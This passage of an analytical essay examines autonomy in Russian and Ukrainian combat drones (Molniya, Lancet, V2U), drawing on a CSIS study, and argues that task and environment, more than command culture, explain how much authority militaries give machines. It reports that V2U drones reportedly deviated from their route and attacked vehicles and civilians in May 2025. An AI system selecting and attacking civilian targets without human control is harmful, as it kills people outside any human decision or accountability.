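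In November 2024, by contrast, the White House had stated in writing that Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A written version of Bessent's account would still settle little, because a person who draws a search area on a map and launches a drone into it is involved in the decision even if the drone then chooses its own target.

### Russian drones that work without a link

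Russia has moved faster on machine autonomy in practice than its diplomacy would require. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 study by Kateryna Bondar, examines how much autonomy Russian drones have. It draws on official documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel.

The simplest case is Molniya, an attack drone of foam and plywood that civilian engineers first built in garages. An operator chooses a target and locks on to it. If jamming then cuts the link, a program follows the object in the camera image and steers the drone into it. The program tracks something that moves and stands out from its background, without identifying it as a tank or a tractor. Early versions cost about $300, and Russia reportedly launched around 2,200 of the longer-range Molniya-2 in September 2025.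 A person still selects the target, so Molniya is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

The Lancet, a more expensive attack drone, has a similar function. One operator said in an interview that he can switch on a feature called "Ira" for the final approach, and that the feature then "takes over and does the job". Ukrainian specialists doubt some of the manufacturer's larger claims. They studied footage of a Lancet attacking a fast sea drone and concluded that a person had probably been steering the Lancet.

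The V2U drone is much more autonomous. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms, navigates by comparing terrain with its sensor readings, and uses an Nvidia computer to recognize vehicles, infrastructure and people. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile phone networks, but those it recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communicating with an operator. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

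The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody could steer the drone or call it off after launch, but weaker evidence of how it chose its targets, since people could have loaded it with a narrow search area or pictures of one particular object. *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar co-wrote a few months later, is more cautious, saying that no country has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, although Russia has come closest.

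In the study's most alarming incident, in May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route when they detected vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. Bondar treats this as a decision by the group, but drones recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected at least some of the seven. The drones may also recognize one another by markings on their wings, though the study presents this as an inference.

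According to the study, Russia kept developing the V2U despite the civilian casualties it caused. If this account is right, it is a problem for one version of the command-culture theory, in which a centralized army might be expected to accept machines that follow a fixed program and reject those that depart from the plan.

### Why jamming can persuade a centralized army

Jamming gives even a controlling headquarters a reason to accept machine autonomy, which it can do without giving junior officers more authority. Suppose an army launches 100 remotely piloted drones, and jamming cuts the link to 60 of them during the final approach. If half of the remaining 40 hit their targets, the army gets 20 hits. If software then guides the 60 drones that lost their link, and 30 percent of those hit, the army gets 18 more, for a total of 38.

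The drone can also fit into a central plan. Headquarters can assign it an area, a time and a type of target, as it would assign a battery a place in an artillery schedule, and will not receive objections or requests for reinforcements from it. Adding a chip to a drone is easier than giving captains more freedom to cope with jamming, which would require the army to train them, trust them and tolerate their mistakes.

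Both armies in Ukraine also avoid jamming without autonomy, by using drones that trail a fiber-optic cable. The pilot keeps control until impact, but the cable adds weight and limits range and payload. An army that put human control above everything else could rely on cables and accept these limits. Russia uses both cables and autonomy, so its leaders do not seem to give human control that priority.

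Ukraine has responded in much the same way. According to *Defining Autonomy*, its drones routinely use AI to recognize targets and help with navigation. Ukraine has strong reasons to save labor as well as to resist jamming, since a single strike by a remotely piloted drone can occupy three to six people. The remaining difference is that nobody has documented a Ukrainian equivalent of the V2U in comparable detail. As far as outsiders can tell, Ukraine has kept people in the decision for longer, but its dependence on Western support and the need to fight among its own civilians could explain that restraint without any difference in command culture.

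The origin of Russian autonomy also complicates the idea that headquarters chose machines because it distrusted people. Volunteers developed the Molniya drone, and the state paid for mass production only after the drone had worked in combat. Kronshtadt, a company that depends on state contracts, had promised since 2021 that one large drone would direct a swarm of up to 10 smaller ones. Bondar found no evidence that anyone has used such a swarm in battle, although this centrally sponsored project fits the Soviet idea of troop control much better than Molniya does.

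Russia has built schools to train drone pilots in large numbers, and it expects to need a million drone specialists, civilian and military, by 2030. Autonomous drones take over the pilot's last few decisions, but Russia's army would be unlikely to train so many more pilots if it saw them mainly as a danger.

### Delegating to people and to machines

When a commander delegates a decision to a lieutenant, the lieutenant can use knowledge the commander lacks, change the method and later defend the result. A commander who launches an autonomous drone may delegate very little, because people have already fixed its target types, search area and limits. Some of those people may outrank the commander, and others may be programmers outside the army. Giving machines more autonomy can therefore leave junior officers with less.

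This could happen in a mission-command army as easily as in a centralized one. Suppose a brigade sets the search areas for every drone in its sector, and its platoon leaders only launch the drones. The drones choose their own targets, but the platoon leaders now decide less than when they flew the drones themselves. If the platoon leaders drew the search areas and chose the targets, the same drones would give them more freedom.

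The available evidence does not suggest that militaries that delegate more to junior personnel also delegate more to machines. The clearest public example of a requirement for high-level approval of autonomous weapons is American, although we would expect such requirements in centralized armies if their headquarters saw machines as a threat to their control. Russia, which has a more centralized tradition, used the V2U in combat without announcing a comparable review, though it may have held one in secret. Some junior personnel in mission-command forces can switch on autonomous modes, as we would expect if a habit of delegation extended to machines, but a Russian Lancet operator can do so too.

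The task and its surroundings are better predictors of a machine's authority than command culture is. The U.S. Navy's Phalanx gun can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a crew may have only seconds to react. The Soviet army faced the same problem, and in the early 1980s it fitted some tanks with Drozd, a system that automatically fired at approaching rockets. Neither military needed modern AI for this, or had to trust the machine to do much more than recognize a small, fast object.

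Militaries are also more willing to grant machines autonomy where there are few civilians. Michael cites an American vessel designed to follow submarines for months without a crew, and South Korea's sentry guns along its border with the North. South Korea says a person supervises the guns, although some documents describe them as fully autonomous. Delegating to a machine is much harder on a road that ambulances use, whether or not the army there practices mission command.
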